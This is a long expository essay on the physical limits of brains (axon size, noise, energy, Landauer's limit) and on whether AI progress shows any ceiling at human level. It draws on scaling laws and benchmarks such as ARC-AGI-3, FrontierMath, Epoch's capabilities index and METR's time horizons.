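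Thicker axons carry pulses faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40 per cent, according to the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, whom Fox interviewed. Many long axons do better because they are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* notes that speed in these axons rises roughly in proportion to width, and that the fastest pulses reach about 100 metres a second.

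Insulated axons still take up a lot of space. Suppose a brain doubled in length, width and height, giving it eight times the volume. To carry a signal across it in the same time, an insulated axon would have to be twice as fast and therefore twice as thick. With four times the cross-section and twice the length, the axon would also take up eight times the volume. The bigger brain could therefore hold eight times as many neurons, but no more of these fast long-distance axons than the small one.

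Larger mammal brains have a larger share of white matter, which consists of long-distance axons. Grey matter contains the bodies of neurons and their local connections. *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Laughlin and Sejnowski, 2003) describes measurements from 59 mammal species, in which the volume of white matter grows roughly as the volume of grey matter to the power of 1.23. White matter makes up 44 per cent of the human cortex. If people had ten times as much grey matter, the same rule would give them 17 times as much white matter, or about 57 per cent of the total.

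Large brains also save space by leaving most pairs of neurons unconnected. Two neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of cortex have about a 1 in 100 chance of being directly connected, while for distant neurons the chance is about 1 in a million. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks larger brains divide into more specialised areas to cope with this sparse wiring, although researchers had long taken such specialisation as a sign of intelligence.

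These drawbacks grow gradually, and evolution has produced ways to reduce them. Wang, Shultz and colleagues (2008), in *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling*, found that from shrews to whales, white matter shifts from thin, slow axons towards thick, fast ones. The fastest carry signals across the cortex in one to five milliseconds. Big brains can therefore keep some fast connections, but the thick axons take up more space.

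### Thinner wires are noisier

If axons were thinner, more neurons would fit in the same space and signals would travel shorter distances. Ion channels, which are protein valves in the axon's wall, limit how thin axons can be. When the channels open, charged atoms flow through and produce the signal. But the channels are so small that heat can open or close them at random.

With many channels, the errors mostly cancel out. If an axon has 10,000 channels and each is open half the time, the number open typically varies by about 1 per cent. With 100 channels, it varies by about 10 per cent. A thin axon also has a high electrical resistance, so the current from one open channel can't drain away along it. If that channel stays open long enough, it can set off a spurious pulse.

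Faisal and Laughlin (2002) simulated this in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* and found that a single channel could trigger more than five false pulses a second in axons less than 0.1 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). In later work, they estimated that communication breaks down at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. The thinnest known axons are about 0.1 micrometres wide, which suggests that evolution has already reached the limit in places. Laughlin gave Fox a higher figure of between 0.15 and 0.2 micrometres, but the lower one fits the anatomy better because some working axons are thinner than 0.15.

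Noise degrades the signals in an axon well before communication fails. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, modelled an axon 0.2 micrometres wide. False pulses appeared about once a second. Fewer than 1 per cent of real pulses were lost, but their timing became less exact as they travelled. Each pulse carried about 3.5 bits of information at the start and 2.6 bits two millimetres further on. These results come from a computer model because it is very hard to record from such thin fibres, but the same kinds of error appeared when Faisal and Laughlin varied the properties of the ion channels widely.

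The average axon in the cortex is about 0.3 micrometres wide and could be at most about three times thinner. This is the best evidence that some part of the brain is close to a physical limit. But the limit is on the width of wires that work by ion channels, so it does not apply to copper wires, which have none.

### Faster signals cost energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb. A neuron can send hundreds of pulses a second, but Laughlin and Sejnowski report that the energy supply allows an average of only about five a second in a rat's cortex and less than one in a person's. Most neurons therefore have to be nearly silent at any moment. On the estimates Laughlin and Sejnowski cite, the brain uses energy most efficiently when between 1 and 16 per cent of neurons are active.

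Precision also takes energy. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of channels, so a signal twice as clear needs four times as many channels and four times the energy. *Why Do Axons Differ in Caliber?* (Perge, Niven and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 16 groups of nerve fibres in five species and similarly concluded that an axon would need more than four times the volume and energy to carry information at twice the rate. Two slow axons can do the same job with only twice the volume and energy of one, which is probably why thin, slow axons are the most numerous.

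So the brain's slowness is at least partly a way of saving energy. Someone with unlimited power and cooling who wanted a faster brain would design it differently.

Fox doesn't conclude that people have reached a maximum. Laughlin told him he doubted that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light, and said "it's more likely you just have a law of diminishing returns". The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth offered a stronger reason for pessimism. He says the circuits for vision, smell and navigation have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals, even though their brains are very different. When separate lineages arrive at the same design, there may be little left to improve. But all these animals build their circuits from neurons with ion channels. They may have found the best way to use those parts, but we can't infer from that what other parts could do.

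### What brain size explains

Neurons use so much energy that it matters how much intelligence they add. Comparisons between species suggest that the number of neurons predicts intelligence better than brain weight does. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but the cow doesn't seem to be any smarter.

In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do. A rodent brain with twice the mass has only about 60 per cent more neurons, while a primate brain with twice the mass has about twice as many. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Fox's 2015 update of his article, reports that a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to hold the 86 billion neurons that people fit into 1.4 kilograms. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have between 20 and 40 billion neurons.

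Roth and Ursula Dicke concluded in 2005 that intelligence across species correlates most closely with the number of neurons in the cortex and how fast they communicate. On that measure people are well ahead of elephants, which have 97 per cent of their neurons in the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement.

Some whales may have more cortical neurons than people. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay about the physics of thinking, cites a count of about 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale, roughly twice the human number. Researchers count neurons in small samples and multiply up, so figures for such a large cortex are uncertain. If the count is right, pilot whales might not be obviously cleverer than people because their widely spaced neurons communicate more slowly, or because the whales use these neurons for something people don't test, such as interpreting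 echoes.

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on cognitive tests. In 2019 Gideon Nave and colleagues compared brain scans with scores on a short reasoning test for 13,608 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found a correlation of 0.19. Simon Cox and colleagues used data from the same study but combined four tests, which gives a more reliable measure, and found 0.28. At that correlation, brain volume accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in scores, and a person whose brain is a tenth larger than average (about one standard deviation) would be expected to score about four IQ points above average.

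Even that small figure may overstate the effect of brain size, since good nutrition in childhood could improve both brain size and test scores. Men's brains are also about 10 per cent larger than women's on average, with little or no difference in average scores. How a brain is organised also seems to matter. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues found that people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. Another group found a similar link with working memory, but in only 29 people.

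None of this supports a forecast for a brain twice the average size, which would be about ten standard deviations above the mean, but it does make the diminishing returns hard to interpret. Fox's sources can calculate how much energy and space an extra neuron would need, but not how much intelligence it would add.

### Limits that brains and machines share

Most of the brain's limits come from its neurons, its food supply or the size of the skull. The table compares them with approximate figures for current computers. Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis, was the largest operating AI data centre in a September 2026 ranking by the research institute Epoch AI.

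| Limit | Human brain | Current computers | Does it bind both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 1,000 watts for a leading AI chip, 946 million for Colossus 2 | No |
| Volume | 1.3 litres | Large buildings | No, but distance delays signals in both |
| Signal speed | Up to 100 metres a second | 150 to 200 million metres a second | Yes: the speed of light, which only machines come near |
| Steps per second | Up to about 1,000 per neuron | About 2 billion per chip circuit | No, though both must get rid of the heat |
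| Noise | Axons fail below about 0.1 micrometres | Transistor gates work at about 0.015 micrometres | Yes, but at different sizes |
| Lifespan | About 80 years | A few years for a chip, but owners can copy what it holds | No |
| Energy to erase one bit | At least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | About the same | Yes, at a given temperature |

A machine could be about 300 kilometres wide before light in a glass fibre took as long to cross it as the fastest axon signal takes to cross a brain. The axon signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain, and light in the fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time.

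Signals travel faster in computers than in brains, but computers also work faster, so they go through more steps while waiting for a signal. Light takes five microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre, and in that time a chip running at two billion steps a second completes 10,000 steps. The fastest pulse in a brain travels about 10 centimetres in the millisecond before a neuron could fire again. A signal therefore takes many more steps to cross a data centre than to cross a brain, so data centre builders have to keep most communication local, as brains evolved to do.

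Noise affects chips as well. Fox warned that when transistors shrank to about 10 nanometres (0.01 micrometres), one stray boron atom could make a transistor unpredictable. He said engineers might solve this by redesigning the transistor, which evolution can't do with neurons. Chipmakers have since changed the transistor's shape so that it depends much less on such atoms. They have also shrunk it more slowly than names like "2-nanometre" imply, as these names no longer refer to any real dimension.

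The last limit in the table comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. When a computer erases a bit, for instance by resetting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before, the lost information has to end up as heat in the surroundings. The least energy this can take depends only on the temperature T, measured from absolute zero, and on Boltzmann's constant k. At body temperature it is

$$kT \ln 2 \approx 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

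A brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has used this kind of calculation to put an upper bound on how much computing a machine would need to match a brain.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell uses Landauer's limit to argue that the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the best that physics allows for a computer of its size. If he is right, engineers will never get much more computation from each joule than the brain does, at least with ordinary kinds of hardware.

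Cannell starts from the premise that a switch can't work reliably at the minimum energy, Landauer's limit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts. By his figures, a switch is wrong 49 per cent of the time at that energy, 1 per cent of the time at 0.1 electronvolts, and almost never at 1 electronvolt. He then assumes that a signal needs about 1 electronvolt more for every nanometre or so of wire. For all the wiring in a brain, at 10 bits a second, that comes to around one watt.

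Cannell next estimates how much energy the synapses use. A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. He assumes that it represents a number by how many charged particles cross it, and that it has to distinguish 256 levels. The random variation in a count of N particles is about √N, so it needs roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication takes about 6,500 electronvolts, and all the synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts for computing, so on his assumptions it doesn't waste much energy.

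*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply, disputes the assumptions. A switch can use a lot of energy to hold a bit safely and then recover most of that energy, so only Landauer's minimum has to be lost. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Multiplication also doesn't require counting particles. A digital method could erase the two 8-bit numbers using 16 × 0.02, or 0.32 electronvolts, about 1/20,000 of Cannell's figure.

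Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of every bit into heat. Research on reversible computers, which recover that energy, is a small field, and he doubts they will be practical at room temperature. He also said that the digital estimate leaves out all the switches and wires inside a multiplier. But he agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

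That is a much weaker claim, because it depends on what engineers can build and not on a law of nature. It also has problems. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that ordinary network cable carries data over 100 metres using less energy per bit per metre than Cannell's lowest estimate. A thick cable isn't a fair model for wires packed into a chip, but the example shows that his figure isn't a universal minimum.

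Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted also doubted that the brain is close to Landauer's limit. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely, according to the foundation's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). In the foundation's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert observes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon.

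The brain is still impressively efficient compared with existing computers. Cannell estimated that a 2021 graphics chip used about 30 times as much power as the brain for a similar amount of arithmetic. His calculations also take the brain's operations as given. Another commenter asked how many of those operations thinking requires, a question that measuring energy use cannot answer.

### Efficiency is not ability

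Even if Cannell is right in every detail, a machine can make up for poor efficiency by using more energy, since efficiency is only the work done per unit of energy. Birds fly a long way on very few calories, as one of Cannell's readers remarked, but an airliner burning jet fuel gets from New York to London much sooner.

The 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 would power about 47 million brains. Now suppose that a machine needed 10,000 times as much power as a brain to do the same work, which is far worse than Cannell expects. The number of brain-equivalents that the site could run would be

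$$\frac{946{,}000{,}000}{20 \times 10{,}000} = 4{,}730$$

Each would use 200 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $20 an hour, less than many skilled workers earn. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the price of the chips and counts power used for cooling as power for computing. More importantly, it assumes that the software already exists. Open Philanthropy gives the same caveat about its own estimates and warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

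Cannell's own figures are more favourable to machines. He calculated that about 1,000 graphics chips could hold a network the size of a brain and run 1,000 copies of it at human speed, using about one kilowatt per copy. At that rate, Colossus 2 could power 946,000 copies. He has also said he doesn't believe humans are near the cap on intelligence. He was arguing against people who expect an AI to become vastly more efficient overnight by rewriting its own code.

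Energy does limit how many such machines there can be. A comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* puts the world's power production at less than five terawatts. That would run at most 250 million machines using 20 kilowatts each, which is 1,000 times as much as a brain uses. Efficiency would therefore matter a lot to a society that wanted billions of artificial workers, but much less to one that wanted a single machine more able than any person.

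### Many brains or one better mind

A developer could use the computing in the 4,730 brain-equivalents in different ways. It could run 4,730 separate workers of human ability, who would produce more as a group but be no cleverer individually. It could instead run one network thousands of times larger than a brain, or let one network think for thousands of times as long.

We can learn little from brains about how intelligent a single, larger network would be. Primates with more neurons are generally more intelligent, which gives some reason to expect the same of larger networks, but the pattern may not hold for pilot whales. A larger network would also be harder to wire than any animal's brain, since every part might need results from every other part. If most of its parts had to be left unconnected, it might work more like a group of separate minds than a single one.

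Machines can, however, carry out long sequences of steps much faster than brains can. A neuron can fire at most about 500 times in half a second, so a mental process that takes half a second can have at most about 500 steps in a row. Laughlin and Sejnowski add that noise may build up across steps, which would further limit the length of a reliable sequence. A chip can carry out a billion steps in the same time and correct its errors along the way. If the best way to recognise a face took 10,000 steps in sequence, brains could not have evolved to do it that way in half a second.

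Cannell thinks such methods would usually waste energy, because fetching data from distant memory takes more energy than doing many simple operations side by side. This objection is again about efficiency, and a developer with enough electricity can ignore it if the results are good enough. Nobody can work out from the physics how good the results would be, because that depends on how much a learning system improves with more computing. The only way to find out is to build larger systems and test them.

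## What the results of scaling show about a limit at human level

If machine intelligence had a ceiling near human ability, each increase in compute would bring a smaller gain than the one before as AI systems approached human scores. The slowdown would affect many different tasks and would have no other explanation, such as a shortage of data, a cut in spending or a test with no harder questions left. Slower progress alone would prove little, because extra compute also brings diminishing returns to systems far below human ability.

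### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its compute. The best-known one comes from Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

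L is the loss, which measures prediction error. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

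Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937$$

With ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens, it gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856 \approx 1.814$$

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the second model needs 100 times as much. The typical probability it assigns to the correct token rises from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent. The part of the loss above E halves, from 0.247 to 0.124, and another hundredfold increase in compute would halve it again. The gains diminish at every scale, and the curve does not bend at human-level ability.

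The constants are less certain than they look. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the Chinchilla paper had rounded its exponents too much. One of that paper's lead researchers confirmed that the program had stopped too early. The new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

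| | 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both | Lowest possible loss (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 constants | 1.937 | 1.814 | 1.69 |
| 2024 constants | 1.974 | 1.886 | 1.817 |

The correction raised E by 0.127, slightly more than the 0.123 improvement expected from a hundredfold increase in compute. The 2022 paper's advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion has held up better. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) both support it.

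### What the lowest possible loss depends on

E limits how well text can be predicted, and it depends on the text rather than on human ability. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies E with the loss of the best possible predictor, which makes it the irreducible error of written language. If a story introduces a dog and is about to give its name, neither a reader nor a machine can be sure whether the next word is Max or Bella.

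People's loss at predicting text is far above the irreducible loss, E. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that a model with only 125 million weights guessed the next token more accurately than any of their 60 volunteers. The Chinchilla formula gives a model that size, trained on 300 billion tokens, a loss of about 2.66, almost a whole unit above E. Practice didn't help the volunteers much, as those who had made more than 500 guesses were still only average. The gap between people and the model was much narrower for tokens that were whole words, so people's unfamiliarity with tokens may explain some of it. Still, small language models already beat people at this task, and larger ones continued to improve.

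The estimated limit also depends on which formula is used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer programs. The Chinchilla formula gave a lowest possible loss well above zero, while a newer one, Farseer, gave a value close to zero. One argument for a value near zero is that almost every long passage in a finite collection is unique, so its beginning determines how it continues. But that doesn't make it possible to predict text that nobody has written yet. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula, which predicted the loss of models outside the fitted range better than Chinchilla's did in most of the paper's tests.

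A recent estimate suggests that models are already close to the limit of how well they can predict text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) puts the lowest possible loss on its test text at about 0.593 bits per byte. The best openly available model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, less than 8 per cent higher.

### From lower loss to greater skill

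Even if that estimate is right, there could be a lot of skill left to gain, because the loss is an average over every token. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult calculation, and that a model improves from a 1 per cent chance of getting it right to 99 per cent. Its average loss falls by

$$\frac{\ln 99}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0005$$

The model has gone from almost always failing at these calculations to almost always succeeding, but a chart of the loss would not show the improvement.

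Chinchilla itself is a less extreme example. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used about the same compute but had four times as many weights and was trained on less data. The formula predicts a loss of 1.993 for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla, a difference of 3 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities if they trained on the same mixture of text. But the relationship between loss and ability on a given task is hard to predict, and a model with a lower loss sometimes scores worse. A developer can therefore use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a lower loss will take, but not what the model will then be able to do. The Chinchilla formula also covers only pretraining, and much recent progress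 has come from reinforcement learning.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*, from December, that OpenAI has nevertheless suggested using its base models' perplexity to track progress. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, L, so a loss of 1.937 is like choosing between about seven equally likely tokens. In the same post, Mowshowitz judges OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be intelligent but less useful than earlier models in many ways.

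### How long machines took to overtake people

Tests of skill are more direct evidence, and games have the longest records. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* reports a finding by Katja Grace of AI Impacts that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually for decades. In 1997 the leading program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

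Neither chess nor Go shows a ceiling at the top of the human range. Chess programs kept improving after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and one that runs on a phone can now beat the world champion. Within two years of AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol at Go, AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than the version that beat him.

Machines crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. When Olga Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people, one was wrong about 12 per cent of the time and the other, who had practised more, about 5 per cent. The winning program's error rate was just under 12 per cent in 2013 and 3.6 per cent in 2015. By 2017 it had fallen to 2.3 per cent, although errors in the official answers make such small differences hard to interpret.

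Chess programs may have taken so long to pass through the range of human players because of their method. Early programs examined every sequence of moves up to a certain length. If looking one move further ahead takes six times as much calculation, and computers double in speed every two years, a program can look one move further about every five years. It will spend decades among human players and improve steadily the whole time, because the human level has no effect on the calculation.

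Many people had expected machines to cross the human range quickly, since an average person's brain is almost the same as Einstein's. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, uses an analogy to explain why that doesn't follow. In a yard full of rocket cars, some barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. An afternoon's repair would make a slow one fast, but someone whose home-made car had just reached two miles an hour wouldn't necessarily have a rocket car soon. Similarly, some of the differences between people may come from harmful mutations in an otherwise identical design, and engineers can learn little from such differences about how hard the design is to reproduce.

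Slate Star Codex discusses other explanations, including that people play chess with brains that evolved for different things. If so, the worst human players may be about as bad as possible, and the human range at chess would be very wide.

The range of human ability is wide, so slow progress through it can be mistaken for a ceiling. In 1980, after years of work by excellent engineers, chess programs were still worse than good players. The same post said in 2017 that self-driving cars had been stalled for a while, better than the worst drivers but worse than the best. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on comparable roads. The company was assessing its own cars, and it compared them with average drivers instead of the best ones, but the stall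 described in 2017 was not permanent.

### Games that measure learning

Chess programs show what a machine can do after an enormous amount of practice. The experience argument is about learning, so a more useful measure is how well a machine does at something new with little practice. ARC-AGI-3, from the foundation that François Chollet co-founded, tests this most directly. An earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), expressed the hope that it would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI.

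ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. Players have to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, and better players need fewer actions. A system's score for a level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the system needs to finish the level and h is roughly the median number among people who finished it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an AI 100, for which the AI gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more.

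When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got that score with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and stores its notes between turns. With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's reasoning between turns, Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

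The higher figure can't fairly be compared with the March one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning. So some of the low scores from earlier in the year probably reflected poor memory between turns as well as poor learning. The like-for-like increase is from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months.

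Human performance is also not quite 100 per cent. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them finished it, so a typical person would not finish them all. A system that scores 62.7 per cent could already be doing better than many of the participants.

The score can't show how far a system has gone beyond people, because a system gets no extra credit for using fewer than about 87 per cent of the human number of actions. The action counts are more informative. With OpenAI's method of preserving reasoning, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

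This is some evidence against Chollet's view that people turn experience into skill with nearly the best possible efficiency. It doesn't refute that view, because before Astra saw the games it had learned from vastly more text and practice than a person gets, and Chollet's definition of intelligence takes such preparation into account. The baseline also comes from ordinary volunteers in a 90-minute session, not from the best players.

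A machine that uses fewer actions than a person may not have learned faster. Suppose a person spends 20 actions discovering the rules of a level and 30 on a clumsy route to the goal. A machine that also needs 20 to discover the rules but calculates a route of 10 will use 40 per cent fewer in total. Still, a general-purpose model approached human learning efficiency from almost nothing in half a year, which would be unexpected if that efficiency were a ceiling that machines struggled to reach.

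Astra's run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Cheaper systems are far behind. One, described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), scored 16.53 on a separate set of hidden games in ARC Prize's competition, where programs have to run without internet access.

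ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most human problems lack.

### FrontierMath and the Epoch index

Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, consists of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The problems changed between those dates, because Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all of FrontierMath and in June 2026 published a corrected version, with 43 problems in place of the original 50.

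A fair comparison has to use the corrected problems throughout. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page that compares several models, gives scores on them. A Google DeepMind model from June 2025 scores 0 per cent, GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, scores 12 per cent, and the best score so far is 100 per cent. The correction therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Few mathematicians could solve a large part of Tier 4 alone, because the problems come from many specialised fields. The scores thus went past individual human ability without levelling off.

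The same page lists scores for ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles that requires no exploration. GPT-5 mini scores 4 per cent and the best model 96 per cent. People averaged about 60 per cent in ARC Prize's own trials, so here too, model scores did not stop at the human average.

A single test can't measure further progress once systems get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI also combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, as exam boards do to compare pupils who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Other models improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 at the start of that period, and the highest score is now 173.

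The index's units are arbitrary, so a straight line doesn't mean that ability grows steadily in every sense. The index also has no mark for human ability, but many of its component tests have human scores, and systems surpassed a good number of those scores during this period. A general slowdown near the human level should have bent the line, but it has stayed straight so far.

### METR's time horizons

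METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the roughly sixtyfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

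The newest values are much less reliable. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in May 2026 it gave "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. To find a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If the model succeeds at nearly all of them, the point where it would fail half the time lies beyond the longest tasks. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of results. METR also said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. So nobody can tell from these measurements whether progress has kept the same pace since the spring.

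Even the reliable part of the record provides little evidence about superhuman skill, because people completed the tasks first. A system could one day complete every task on METR's list and still be no better than a patient expert. The record does show that systems moved from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take them several hours, with no sign that progress was slowing.

### Tests written and marked by people

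A sceptic can object that people write the questions and decide the right answers, so a test can't show ability that its authors don't have. Every test also stops at 100 per cent. Suppose a model's ability x increases by one unit a year and its score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model's ability can rise at a constant rate while its yearly gains on a test shrink. Starting from 50 per cent, for example, it might score 73, 88, 95 and 98 in the following years, so that the yearly gain falls from 23 points to 3. Epoch AI similarly warns that going from 90 to 95 per cent may be harder than going from 50 to 55.

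This objection weakens the evidence that machines are far above people, but it doesn't support a ceiling at human level. Scores flatten because the test has a top mark, and they would do so even if ability had no limit. If there were a real ceiling, scores on questions with correct answers would level off well short of 100 per cent while developers kept adding compute. The best measures are those without a top mark, such as chess ratings and unsolved problems. Systems have surpassed people on both, most recently with the mathematical proofs of 2026.

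### Where nobody can check the answer

Progress has been fastest where software can check an answer, as in mathematics and programming. In other fields, reinforcement learning often rewards a model for pleasing human judges, so a limit near human ability is plausible there.

But the limit comes from what the judges can recognise, which is usually more than they can produce. Most people can tell that a song is good without being able to write a good one. A model could therefore become better than almost any writer before its readers stopped noticing improvements. Some judgements that nobody can check today, such as forecasts, will also be easy to check later.

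The uneven pace supports a narrower claim than either main argument makes. Current training methods may stop near human level at tasks where human approval is the only measure of success. This limit would come from relying on human approval, so it would not apply to a machine that could test its ideas against the world.

### Each gain costs more

The Chinchilla formula implies that halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 100 times as much compute. Genewein and colleagues explain that if each equal gain in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, even exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. If ability is instead proportional to effective compute, they note, it will grow exponentially too. The straight line in Epoch's index fits the first possibility better, although measuring ability in different units could change the line's shape.

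Developers have been able to pay for such increases so far. Effective compute that grows tenfold a year grows 100-fold in two years. But much of that growth comes from spending, which at the recent rate becomes almost 100 times larger in five years, and no company or country can keep that up for long.

If spending stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent rates, effective compute would still grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year. The same hundredfold increase would then take about three years instead of two, so progress would slow by a third, whatever level machines had reached. Rising costs are therefore a good reason to expect slower progress at some point, but not a ceiling at human level, and cheaper computing could later end any pause.

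### Research gets harder

Improvements in hardware and algorithms may also become harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the number of researchers in several fields with the progress they made. For the American economy as a whole, they found that the average researcher's contribution to growth fell by half about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort in the same time to keep growth constant.

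One of their cases is computer chips, where research rose eighteenfold. Chips kept improving at a nearly constant exponential rate because companies hired the extra researchers. So ideas can become much harder to find for decades without progress slowing.

Bloom's findings are evidence that progress will slow if research effort stops growing. They don't support a ceiling at human level, since the work got harder because earlier researchers had already found the easier improvements. A more intelligent researcher would face the same shortage of easy ideas but might find the remaining ideas faster.

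### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI, which could offset the rising difficulty of that research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) doubts that it will do much more. He estimates that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration and argues that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace.

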